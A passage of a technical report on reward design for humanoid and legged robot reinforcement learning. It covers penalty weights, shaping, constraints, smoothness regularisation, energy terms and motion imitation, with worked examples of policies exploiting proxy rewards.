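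A penalty on squared torque favours spreading a load across motors. Two motors that split 40 N·m equally incur a penalty of $20^2+20^2=800$, while one motor carrying it alone incurs 1,600. With absolute values, the penalty would be 40 in both cases. Squared torque is also a rough proxy for the heat the motors produce.

Limit penalties usually start before the limit is reached. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) starts them at 80% of each motor's maximum torque and 90% of each joint's range. It also penalises the second difference of the action, $a_t-2a_{t-1}+a_{t-2}$, which is zero for a target that moves steadily and large for one that keeps reversing.

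### Weights from a working system

In *PhysHSI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 to carry boxes, sit on chairs, lie on beds and stand up again. Their reward is the sum of a task reward, a style reward for resembling human motion, and seven penalties. The right-hand column below shows the penalty per step for an example movement of one joint. This assumes the usual forms, in which velocity, acceleration, torque and action change are squared, and the penalty for exceeding each of the three limits is proportional to the excess.

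| Penalty | Weight | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 0.0002 | 10 rad/s | 0.02 |
| Joint acceleration | 0.0000001 | 500 rad/s² | 0.025 |
| Torque | 0.0001 | 50 N·m | 0.25 |
| Change of action | 0.03 | 1 unit | 0.03 |
| Joint position limit | 5 | 0.05 rad over | 0.25 |
| Joint velocity limit | 0.001 | 2 rad/s over | 0.002 |
| Torque limit | 0.1 | 5 N·m over | 0.5 |

The largest weight is fifty million times the smallest, but the example penalties differ only by a factor of 250, because most of the spread in the weights comes from the units. In a fast movement, the weight of 0.0000001 on acceleration produces about the same penalty as the weight of 0.0002 on velocity. For comparison, a robot that has delivered its box receives 7.7 points of task reward per step, before the task reward and the penalties are both multiplied by 0.7.

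Despite these seven penalties, fast, jerky shortcuts appeared, especially late in training. The rewards for walking to the box, lifting it, carrying it and putting it down add up, so a robot that rushes through the stages earns more reward. In response, Wang and colleagues raised the weight of the style reward as training went on and added a smoothness term that acts on the policy network.

They also trained a comparison policy without human motion to imitate. Eight gait and posture terms replaced the style reward, including a weight of 10 on pelvis height, 2 on vertical speed, 1 on orientation and 0.5 on hip angles. With 15 hand-set weights in total, the policy succeeded in 73–93% of test episodes, depending on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rated clips of the motion for human likeness, gave it only 0.5 to 1.7 out of 5. The rating is also a proxy, but such low scores suggest that the penalties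 still allowed a lot of strange movement.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot can reach violently, reach calmly or stand still. The score for each behaviour is its total task reward over the episode minus $\lambda$ times its total effort. Standing still earns a little task reward because the hand starts fairly near the target.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Effort | Score at $\lambda=0.1$ | Score at $\lambda=1$ | Score at $\lambda=20$ |
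|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent reach | 100 | 50 | **95** | 50 | −900 |
| Calm reach | 90 | 10 | 89 | **80** | −110 |
| Standing still | 10 | 2 | 9.8 | 8 | **−30** |

The calm reach overtakes the violent one when

$$90-10\lambda > 100-50\lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda > 0.25$$

and standing still overtakes the calm reach when

$$10-2\lambda > 90-10\lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda > 10$$

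Any weight between 0.25 and 10 therefore gives the right answer, which looks like a comfortable margin. It is much narrower at the start of training, when the robot can do neither reach. Suppose its first clumsy attempts earn 30 points with an effort of 60. They beat standing still only if

$$30-60\lambda > 10-2\lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda < 0.34$$

At a weight of 1, a clumsy attempt scores −30 and standing still scores 8, so PPO will make attempts less likely. The robot may then never discover the calm reach, which would score 80. A fixed weight must be between 0.25 and 0.34 to avoid both problems.

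This is why engineers use penalties that grow during training. The engineer can start the weight $\lambda$ at 0.1, let the robot learn to reach in whatever way it finds, and then raise the weight to 1. The increase should be gradual. While the robot still reaches violently, standing still earns more reward than reaching once $\lambda$ passes about 1.9, so a sudden jump to 5 could make it stop reaching altogether. A schedule also requires the engineer to choose a starting weight, a final weight and a rate of increase.

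Real movements vary continuously between violent and calm, which makes the weight less sensitive than one might expect. Take a reach over a fixed distance in time $T$, with a penalty on squared acceleration. Acceleration scales as $1/T^2$, so its square, added up over the reach, scales as $1/T^3$. If arriving later costs $c$ points per second, the robot minimises

$$cT + \frac{\lambda k}{T^3}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad T^* = \Big(\frac{3\lambda k}{c}\Big)^{1/4}$$

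where $k$ depends on the distance. Making the reach take twice as long requires 16 times the weight. Adjusting such a weight by 20% changes almost nothing, and engineers have good reason to search in factors of ten.

### Getting by with fewer penalties

*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) trained the G1 to follow recorded human motion with only three penalties. The first penalises joints for exceeding soft limits, and the second reduces jitter by penalising changes between consecutive actions. The third penalises self-contact, based on the number of body parts, excluding the hands and feet, that press against the rest of the robot. With the same settings throughout, the real robot sprinted, did two cartwheels in a row and jumped with a full turn.

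The reward has no term for torque, power or posture. Tracking the reference motion constrains posture, since the robot loses reward when its trunk and limbs are in the wrong place. The PD controller partly regulates effort. Liao and colleagues used soft gains and scaled the actions so that, with the joint at rest in its default pose, an action of 1 commands a quarter of the motor's maximum torque. With gains this soft, the target angle mainly sets the torque, so they deliberately let it go beyond the joint's range. The target therefore doesn't keep the actual joint angle within that range, which explains why they kept the joint-limit penalty.

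Jung, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *PreCi*, used only two penalties on the humanoid Digit, one on torque and one on rocking of the body. They first trained the policy to copy a conventional walking controller. When they fine-tuned it with an earlier method, it learned to swing each foot inward, which improved its reward for following sideways speed commands but narrowed its stance. On uneven ground in a second simulator, the robot tripped over its own feet. The torque penalty and a smoothness penalty were both active, but a narrow stance can be smooth and require little torque.

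Their remedy was another kind of penalty, on departures from the old controller's action $a^E$:

$$w\,e^{-\dot z^2/\sigma}\,\lVert a^E-\mu(s)\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action and $\dot z$ is the vertical speed of the body. The old controller assumes that the body stays at a constant height, so its output becomes less reliable as $\dot z$ grows, and the exponential weakens the penalty to match. With this varying weight, the robot crossed every terrain in the test, whereas with a constant weight it followed its commands too poorly to finish the last terrain.

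Planning can restrain motion in a similar way. In *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran model predictive control during training and rewarded a 29-joint humanoid for keeping its centre of mass close to the predicted path. This guidance replaced the ordinary rewards for following speed commands, along with penalties on body rotation (weight 0.05), angular momentum (0.02) and foot slip (0.1). The trained policy runs without the planner, and it pushed a 290 kg cart on hardware. Engineers still have plenty to tune, because the method adds five reward terms with weights from 0.002 to 2, and the planner has its own cost function.

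### Shaping that keeps the best policy

The terms described so far change which policy is best, and an engineer adds them for that purpose. Potential-based shaping gives the robot hints without changing the best policy. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$ that is high in promising states, and adds

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward. The robot gains points for moving to a better state and loses them again when it moves back. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

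$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $\Phi$ is zero wherever an episode ends, or the episode is very long, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the robot started. The best policy is therefore the same for any choice of $\Phi$, as Andrew Ng and co-workers proved in 1999.

In the worked example, potential-based shaping would shift the scores for the violent reach, the calm reach and standing still by the same amount, so the violent reach would still score highest by 10 points. Shaping cannot remove an exploit that is the best policy under the reward. It can help only when training has settled on a worse policy.

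Jeon and colleagues tested both kinds of shaping in simulation on the MIT Humanoid, a running robot whose arms they held fixed. All the policies had the same ordinary penalties on torque, action change and limits. The first group had nothing added, the second also received direct rewards for an upright trunk, a pelvis height of 0.60 m and symmetrical legs, and the third received rewards for the same three quantities in potential form. They trained ten policies of each kind and compared them on the part of the reward that all three groups shared.

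The policies without shaping ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. Potential shaping learned only slightly faster than direct shaping, but its results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.9. It also constrained the robot less, with an average pelvis height of 0.639 m, while direct shaping kept the average at 0.596 m, almost exactly the target.

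Direct and potential-based shaping differed most clearly when the team varied each shaping weight from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Large direct weights made the policy follow the shaping terms and run worse. The reward for an upright trunk was the most harmful, since a runner has to lean into turns. The potential-based versions worked across most of the range.

One change complicates this result. Training with the exact formula was unstable, so Jeon and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 inside $F$ while still discounting the return by 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up strict invariance, and a little algebra shows how much. The shaping terms now add up to

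$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

The last sum is a direct reward for $\Phi$ at one hundredth of the weight. This may explain some of the tolerance to large weights, because a potential with ten times the weight acts in the long run like a direct reward with a tenth of the original weight.

There are two possible explanations for the corrected legs. Jeon and colleagues suspect that turned-in legs helped the robot stay up early in training and that the gait then persisted. If so, the gait was never the best policy, and shaping helped training move past it. The potential-shaped policies scored slightly higher on the shared reward, which supports this explanation. The small leftover direct reward could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, the engineer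 still has to choose $\Phi$ and set ordinary weights for anything, such as torque, that should affect the final policy.

### Limits instead of weights

Engineers often know a limit when they don't know a weight. The maximum torque of a knee motor is in the manufacturer's data, but nobody publishes how many points of task reward a newton-metre is worth. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. The policy maximises its return $J_R$ while the expected total $J_{C_i}$ of each unwanted quantity stays below a limit $d_i$:

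$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i \ \text{ for all } i$$

In the worked example, any limit on effort between 10 and 50 rules out the violent reach and allows the calm one. If the task reward doubles, the limit can stay the same, but a penalty weight would have to double too. A limit below 10 is too low, because only standing still satisfies it.

The oldest way to solve the problem turns each limit back into a penalty, with a weight that adjusts itself. The Lagrangian is

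$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \ J_R(\pi) - \sum_i\lambda_i\big(J_{C_i}(\pi)-d_i\big)$$

and after each update the program changes the weights, called multipliers, by

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i+\eta\,(J_{C_i}-d_i)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. A multiplier rises while the robot is over the limit and falls while it is under.

With a limit of 12 in the example, the multiplier moves towards 0.25, where the violent and calm reaches score the same. Just above that value, the calm reach scores higher, so the effort is 10 and the multiplier falls. Just below it, the violent reach scores higher, so the effort jumps to 50 and the multiplier rises again. A large step can also carry the multiplier far above 0.25, towards values at which standing still scores highest. Real policies change more smoothly, but *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues,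 2023) describes the same weakness: Lagrangian methods are sensitive to their settings and often train unstably.

A limit on average effort also allows occasional violent movements. A policy that reaches violently 5% of the time and calmly otherwise has an average effort of exactly 12, which satisfies the constraint. Its average return is 90.5, half a point higher than that of a policy that always reaches calmly, but the violent reaches could still damage the robot.

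Kim and colleagues used a barrier instead of multipliers. In its basic form, the method maximises

$$J_R(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_i \log\big(d_i-J_{C_i}(\pi)\big)$$

where $t$ sets how sharp the barrier is. The logarithm plunges as a quantity approaches its limit, so the policy keeps its distance. It's undefined once the policy is over the limit, which an untrained robot nearly always is. The team therefore adapted the limits to what the current policy could achieve and used the steep slope of the barrier to guide it towards the intended ones.

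They trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot with more than ten constraints but only three reward terms, and changed only one reward coefficient between robots. They report that tuning a conventional reward often takes several months. Joint-angle limits can come from the file that describes each robot, and the same trotting-gait constraint applies to large and small quadrupeds. But someone still has to choose that gait and every other style constraint, because no data sheet specifies them.

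### Cutting off future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, replaced the average limit with a consequence for each violation. CaT stands for Constraints as Terminations. Let $c_i^+$ be the amount by which a step violates constraint $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ a running average of the worst recent violation. The method computes a termination probability

$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i\ \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

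and multiplies the reward for this step and all later ones by $1-\delta$. The simulated robot carries on moving, so it can learn to recover.

The effect is severe even when $\delta$ is small. With one point per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that never violates anything has a return of 100. If it violates a constraint at every step with $\delta=0.05$, its return is

$$\frac{1-\delta}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)} = \frac{0.95}{0.0595}\approx 16$$

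At $\delta=0.25$ the return is about 3. Multiplying every reward by ten would also multiply these losses by ten, so the balance between task and constraint doesn't depend on the scale of the reward.

For the four-legged robot Solo-12, the team wrote more than 60 constraints. The constraints against knee or trunk collisions and excessive foot forces were hard, with $p_i=1$. The others, such as those on torque, joint speed, acceleration and change of action, were soft, with $p_i$ rising from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, for the same reason that a penalty weight is increased over time. When the team made every constraint hard, the robot earned no reward. If an untrained robot had a 5% chance of violating each of 60 constraints independently, it would violate at least one on 95% of its steps, leaving hardly any reward to learn from.

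On flat ground in simulation, CaT policies exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time and earned an average of 683 points. A competing constrained version of PPO exceeded a limit 8% of the time and earned 593. These are averages over four training runs for one robot. The team then ran CaT policies on the real robot, which climbed stairs, a steep slope and a high platform while external cameras tracked its position.

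The style constraints applied only on nearly flat terrain. On rough ground, the robot could tilt its body or spread its hips as needed. This is a practical way to handle the conflict between tasks described in the previous section, but it requires a rule for deciding when to turn the constraints off.

CaT has loopholes too. It uses only the largest termination probability, so a robot that is already breaking one constraint badly can break others less badly with no added penalty. The method also assumes that rewards are never negative, because if they were, the robot could gain by violating constraints on purpose, just as it can gain by falling early. The engineer still sets every limit, sorts the constraints into hard and soft, and chooses how $p_i$ grows.

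### Smoothness in the policy itself

The penalty on change of action has a flaw that comes from how PPO explores. During training, the action is the network's average output $\mu$ plus random noise. If the noise in each of $n$ joints has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent from step to step, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu_t-\mu_{t-1}\rVert^2 + 2n\sigma^2$$

The noise alone incurs a penalty of 1.7 points a step with 29 joints, the *PhysHSI* weight of 0.03 and, for illustration, $\sigma=1$, even if the network's output never changes. A penalty meant to stop jitter can therefore discourage exploration, or push the average reward below zero, in which case falling over early can increase the total reward.

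One alternative is to leave the reward alone and add the smoothness term to the loss that trains the network. Mysore and co-workers introduced the best-known version, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It maximises

$$J_\pi - \lambda_T\,\lVert\mu(s_t)-\mu(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert\mu(s_t)-\mu(s_t')\rVert$$

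where $s_t'$ is a slightly altered copy of the state $s_t$. The first term makes consecutive actions similar, and the second makes the policy respond similarly to similar states, so that sensor noise doesn't shake the motors. Both use the noise-free output, and the gradient reaches the network directly instead of through sampled returns.

Mysore and co-workers demonstrated the problem on a one-dimensional task with no noise or complicated physics, in which the ideal action equals the state. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a policy that switched abruptly between extremes to reach the goal as fast as possible. With CAPS, the policy came much closer to the ideal. On every task they tried, including control of a real quadrotor drone, CAPS gave smoother actions with at least comparable performance. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement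 Learning* (2024) notes that in those experiments the term for consecutive actions mattered more than the term for similar states.

Lipschitz-constrained policies take the second term further. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Chen and co-workers encouraged this property in humanoid policies by penalising a gradient, and *DAMP* (2026) still uses the same loss with PPO for humanoid walking:

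$$\mathcal{L}_{GP} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_s\log\pi(a\mid s)\rVert^2\big]$$

This loss depends on exploration noise as well. For a policy with Gaussian noise of fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ in every joint, it works out as

$$\mathcal{L}_{GP} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_s\mu(s)\rVert_F^2\big]$$

where the norm adds up the squared sensitivity of every action to every input. Halving the noise makes the penalty four times as strong for the same network. A policy can also lower the penalty by acting more randomly, without becoming any smoother. Jung and colleagues avoided this by penalising the gradient of $\mu$ itself, which they justify on the grounds that $\mu$ is what runs on the robot. They began with a strict limit on the largest gradient in any state and then, following Chen and co-workers, replaced it with a weighted penalty on the average. As with other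 averages, a low value doesn't rule out a few states in which the policy reacts violently, and they had to tune the weight by hand.

Computing these gradients takes a lot of graphics memory. In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025), Shin and co-workers used a cheaper method that limits the network's weights directly. The largest singular value of a weight matrix $W_i$ is the most by which that layer can stretch its input, so for the usual activation functions

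$$L \le \prod_i \sigma_{\max}(W_i)$$

Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value keeps the product of these values at 1, and a scaling factor can then set the desired bound on the network's sensitivity. The bound holds for every state, but it can be much higher than the actual sensitivity, so a network that satisfies it may be more sluggish than necessary. Shin and co-workers report results comparable to those of the gradient penalty, both in simulation and on a real humanoid.

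A single constant for the whole policy is a blunt instrument in any case. Part of the reason is that the policy changes how stiff the robot feels. With the controller described at the start of the report, which adds $0.5\,a$ to the default angle, a joint's effective stiffness is

$$-\frac{\partial\tau}{\partial q} = k_p\Big(1-0.5\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial q}\Big)$$

If the policy lowers its action by 2 for each radian the joint moves, the joint becomes twice as stiff as its gain alone would make it. A robot might need stiff legs to hold its weight but soft arms to absorb a knock.

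In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) convert a maximum stiffness, which the engineer specifies in physical units, into a limit on the policy's sensitivity. The limit can differ between directions and states. The penalty is the squared excess over the limit, so it is zero for any policy that stays within it. The ordinary gradient penalty has no such threshold and is minimised by a policy that ignores its sensors and holds one pose. He and Nakamura report steadier walking, better resistance to impacts, less oscillation and lower energy use on humanoid robots.

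An engineer can also smooth the commands after the policy produces them. In *SignBot*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) passed a signing robot's joint targets through an algorithm that finds the fastest path within set limits on velocity, acceleration and jerk. They also kept commands away from the joints' physical limits, where slight differences between simulator and hardware could make a motor lose power. A filter like this works with any policy, but it delays the robot's response, which matters less for signing than for catching a fall. A policy trained without the filter also has not learned to allow for the delay.

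None of these methods affects a movement that is wrong but steady, such as holding the waist joint at its limit or leaning for a long time, because the movement is already smooth.

### Minimising energy

Energy is attractive to penalise because it has a physical meaning and applies to the whole body at once. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained four-legged robots to move with as little mechanical energy as possible, without prescribing a gait. On flat ground, the real robots developed different regular gaits at different speeds, similar to those of horses and sheep. On rough ground, the same approach produced irregular steps, like those of animals on such ground.

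In an invented example, walking at $v$ metres per second takes $20+60v^2$ watts and trotting takes $80+20v^2$. Walking uses less power below about 1.2 m/s and trotting uses less above it, so a controller that minimises power would change gait with speed without anyone specifying the switch. A posture penalty tuned for walking would hinder this change.

The robot must also have a reason to move, since standing still uses the least energy of all. Even a well-chosen weight makes it a little slow. If the speed reward is the Gaussian kernel from earlier in the report, with width $\sigma$, its slope at the commanded speed is zero while the energy saved by slowing down is not. The shortfall is roughly

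$$v_{\text{cmd}}-v \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\lambda\,\frac{dP}{dv}$$

where $P$ is power. With $\sigma=0.5$ m/s and an energy penalty that grows by 0.4 points per m/s, the robot walks 0.05 m/s too slowly.

Engineers can cap energy use instead of adding a weighted energy penalty to the reward. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) constrains smoothness, and cites ECO, a 2026 method that constrains energy in humanoid walking. With an energy cap, the engineer has to choose the limit, and one that suits level ground may be too low for stairs.

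An energy penalty that produces animal-like gaits on a quadruped may not produce human-like gaits on a humanoid, because the humanoid's lowest-energy gait depends on its own motors and joints. A penalty on mechanical energy also misses the effort of holding a static pose, such as standing with deeply bent knees. Adding a term proportional to the squared torque, $\tau^2$, accounts for the heat this effort generates in the motors. Engineers can set the term's weight by measuring the motor's electrical resistance and torque constant.

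## Human motion data as a restraint

Penalties and constraints describe movements the engineer doesn't want, so each new exploit may need a new term. With recorded motion, the engineer instead supplies examples of acceptable movement, and training keeps the policy's movement close to them. The recordings cover the waist, the free arm and the rhythm of the steps without a separate weight for each.

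### Staying near trusted behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing a policy with a base policy, and they derive a remedy from the same comparison. A proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy visits. Optimisation can lead the policy into other situations, where the correlation may not hold, so the remedy is to penalise the policy for going there.

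Their penalty uses the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the share of its discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The chi-squared divergence compares this with the base policy's occupancy measure:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

It is zero when the two match and grows quickly when $\pi$ spends time where the base policy rarely goes. Let $G$ be the new policy's gain over the base policy in true reward $R$, and $\tilde G$ its gain in the proxy $\tilde R$, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy, $\sigma_R$ or $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. If the two rewards have correlation $r$, then

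$$G \ \ge\ \frac{\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Deriving the bound starts with rescaling both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. Only the remainder can raise the proxy without raising the true reward, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average can change by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

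Suppose $r=0.8$ and training raises the proxy score by 2 standard deviations. The base policy leans heavily 0.1% of the time, and the new policy does so 10% of the time but otherwise visits the same situations in the same proportions. The divergence is then 9.8, and the bound guarantees that the true reward improves by at least 0.15 standard deviations. If the new policy instead leans heavily 20% of the time, the divergence is 39.6 and the bound falls to −2.2, so the true reward may have dropped by as much as 2.2 standard deviations.

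Training therefore maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The right side of the bound is zero for the base policy, so a policy that actually maximises this objective can't do worse than the base policy on the true reward, though it may not do any better. The guarantee also requires the base policy to visit, at least occasionally, every state and action that the new policy visits.

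Many developers of language models penalise departures from a base policy by comparing the probabilities of actions in each state. In a long episode, however, small changes in action can add up. A robot that leans a tenth of a degree further at each control step is leaning 10 degrees further after two seconds. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can give a bound like the one above.

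They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a chatbot and a small grid world. In the traffic task, where optimising average speed alone had led the cars to block the on-ramps, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions raised the true reward to −1,150, roughly halving the base policy's loss. Training directly on the true reward gave −930. In the insulin task, the base policy scored −72,600. The same penalty raised this to −47,600, while a chi-squared penalty on action probabilities alone did slightly worse than the base policy, at −74,800. These are medians of five runs, each at the penalty weight that gave the best true reward. A designer who can't compute the true reward can't choose the weight that way, and also doesn't know the correlation that the formula for $\lambda$ requires.

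None of these tasks involves a robot's movement. Human recordings also fit the theorem poorly, because they contain poses but no motor commands, and no policy running on the robot produced them. The theorem is a good reason to stay near trusted behaviour, but its guarantee does not cover any of the methods below.

### Following a recorded movement

The most direct method rewards the policy for copying a recording frame by frame. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, developed it for simulated characters in computer animation. The policy receives the state of the body and a phase between 0 and 1, which marks the current point in the recording. Thirty times a second it sets target angles for PD controllers. The reward combines imitation with a task:

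$$r = \omega^I r^I + \omega^G r^G, \qquad r^I = 0.65\,r^p+0.1\,r^v+0.15\,r^e+0.1\,r^c$$

The four imitation terms compare joint angles, joint speeds, the positions of the hands and feet, and the position of the centre of mass with the recording. The largest is

$$r^p=\exp\Big(-2\sum_j \Delta_j^2\Big)$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the error at joint $j$ in radians. The others have the same shape.

The sum includes every joint, so none can drift to its stop without penalty, as Bora's waist did. A 45-degree twist in one joint lowers $r^p$ from 1 to 0.29, which reduces the imitation reward by 0.46 out of a maximum of 1. An error of 5 degrees lowers $r^p$ by only 1.5%, because the function is flat near its peak.

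To copy acrobatics, Peng and colleagues also had to change how episodes started and ended. A character that always starts at the beginning of a backflip has to learn the jump before it reaches the landing, and until it can land, jumping earns less reward than staying on the ground. They therefore started each episode at a random moment in the recording, sometimes in mid-air. They also ended the episode when the torso or head touched the floor, so that the character lost all further reward and the training data did not fill up with failed attempts to get up. Without these changes, training on such movements often failed.

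The simulated humanoid learned 24 skills. Its imitation return, scaled so that the maximum is 1, was 0.99 for walking, 0.95 for running, 0.73 for a backflip and 0.49 for a front flip.

Imitation can also make up for a loose task reward. In one task the character had to travel in a given direction, and the reward penalised it for going too slowly but not for going too fast. HumanoidBench's walking reward does the same. If the character were also rewarded for imitating a recorded walk, sprinting would lower its imitation reward, which would limit its speed.

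The same pressure to match the recording gets in the way when a task requires a different movement. If a box is 20 cm lower than the one the actor picked up, the policy has to give up some imitation reward to reach it. Frame-by-frame tracking also fixes the timing, so a robot that pauses to recover its balance loses reward until it catches up. Tracking is still used on real humanoids, as in BeyondMimic, which needed only three penalties alongside it.

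### Rewarding a resemblance

Peng and co-workers introduced adversarial motion priors for animation in 2021. The method rewards the policy for moving like the recordings in general, without specifying which frame to copy. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a real four-legged robot, the A1.

A second network, the discriminator $D$, receives two consecutive states and learns to output 1 if they come from the recordings and −1 if they come from the policy. It minimises

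$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(D-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[(D+1)^2\big]+\frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\lVert\nabla D\rVert^2\big]$$

The last term keeps the discriminator's output from changing steeply around the recorded motion, which makes training more stable. The policy then receives a style reward

$$r^s=\max\big[0,\ 1-0.25\,(D-1)^2\big]$$

alongside the task reward, with weights of 0.65 and 0.35. The policy and the discriminator train in alternation, so each improvement in the policy's imitation gives the discriminator harder examples.

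A short calculation shows how strongly this holds the policy back. Without the last term, the best discriminator for a transition that has density $p$ in the data and $q$ under the policy is $D=(p-q)/(p+q)$. Substituting this into the style reward gives

$$r^s = 1-\Big(\frac{q}{p+q}\Big)^2$$

The policy therefore earns 0.75 when it matches the data and at least 0 however far it departs. The table compares three unweighted penalties: the loss, the chi-squared penalty, and one based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which developers of language models commonly use.

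| How much more often the policy makes a movement than the data ($q/p$) | Style reward lost | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 6.9 | 999 |

Once a movement is clearly unlike the data, making it stranger reduces the style reward by almost nothing more. The balance between the style and task rewards is therefore critical. With the A1's weights, a policy that abandons the style completely loses about 0.49 points a step, while a task reward with a maximum of 1 can add at most 0.35. The FarReach reward has a maximum of 5, so at the same weight it could add up to 1.75 points, easily outweighing the lost style reward.

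Escontrela and colleagues trained the A1 to follow speed commands, using 4.5 seconds of German Shepherd motion that they had converted to the robot's proportions. In simulation, they compared this policy with one trained on only the task reward and another with 13 hand-built style terms, most of them penalties like those in the previous section.

| Reward | Speed at a command of 0.4 m/s | Speed at a command of 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport at 0.4 m/s | Cost of transport at 1.6 m/s |
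|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.42 | 1.61 | 14.0 | 5.2 |
| Task and 13 hand-built terms | 0.41 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Task and learned style | 0.36 | 1.52 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The policy trained with only the task reward tracked the commanded speed most accurately, but it moved by vibrating its feet violently against the ground. Escontrela and colleagues considered it too dangerous to run on the robot. The policy with hand-built style terms and the policy with a learned style term both missed the commanded speed by an average of 0.06 m/s over four commands, but the policy with the learned style term used less energy at every speed.

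On the real robot, the policy with the learned style changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, and it could follow speeds that the dog never reached in the recordings. Escontrela and colleagues attribute the efficiency to the economical gaits that dogs have evolved. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the hand-built reward had no term for power and only a tiny weight on torque. An engineer who cared about energy could probably have closed some of the efficiency gap. The experiment does show that a few seconds of data can replace 13 reward terms and their weights.

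### Commanding a pretrained tracker

A policy can also learn to imitate human motion once, before it is trained on any task. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) introduces Puppeteer, which controls a simulated 56-joint humanoid with two separate agents that both use the planning algorithm TD-MPC2.

The lower agent, a tracker, trains on 836 clips of human motion, learning to move the joints so that the head, hands and feet follow those in the clip. The researchers train it for about 12 days on one graphics card, then freeze it. The upper agent then trains on a task for about four days. It receives camera images and the state of the body, and outputs target positions for the head, hands and feet, which the tracker tries to follow.

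The task reward contains no style term. The restraint comes from the tracker, which was trained only to produce human movements. The upper agent can still set target positions that no person would adopt, and the frozen tracker's response to them is unpredictable. The tracker therefore strongly favours human-like motion but does not guarantee it.

The researchers compared Puppeteer with TD-MPC2 trained end to end, which controls all 56 joints directly. Five of the eight tasks used vision, and these included jumping over hurdles and gaps, climbing stairs and steering around walls. The vision tasks rewarded forward speed, and episodes ended if anything except a foot touched the floor. Both methods achieved similar returns on every task except the stairs.

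End-to-end TD-MPC2 rolled up the stairs and got a higher return than Puppeteer, which walked, so a benchmark that reported only returns would have ranked TD-MPC2 first. Rolling seems to break the rule about touching the floor, so the steps may not have counted as floor. The reward increased with speed and the rolling robot was faster, which makes this an unusually clear case of reward hacking.

In a rating study, 46 students watched pairs of clips lasting about ten seconds and chose the more natural movement. Puppeteer was preferred in 96% of responses, and the other 4% rated it and end-to-end TD-MPC2 equally natural. Measurements on the hurdles task agree with the ratings. Puppeteer's torso was 96 cm high on average, compared with 86 cm for TD-MPC2, and its training episodes lasted 101 steps, compared with 71.

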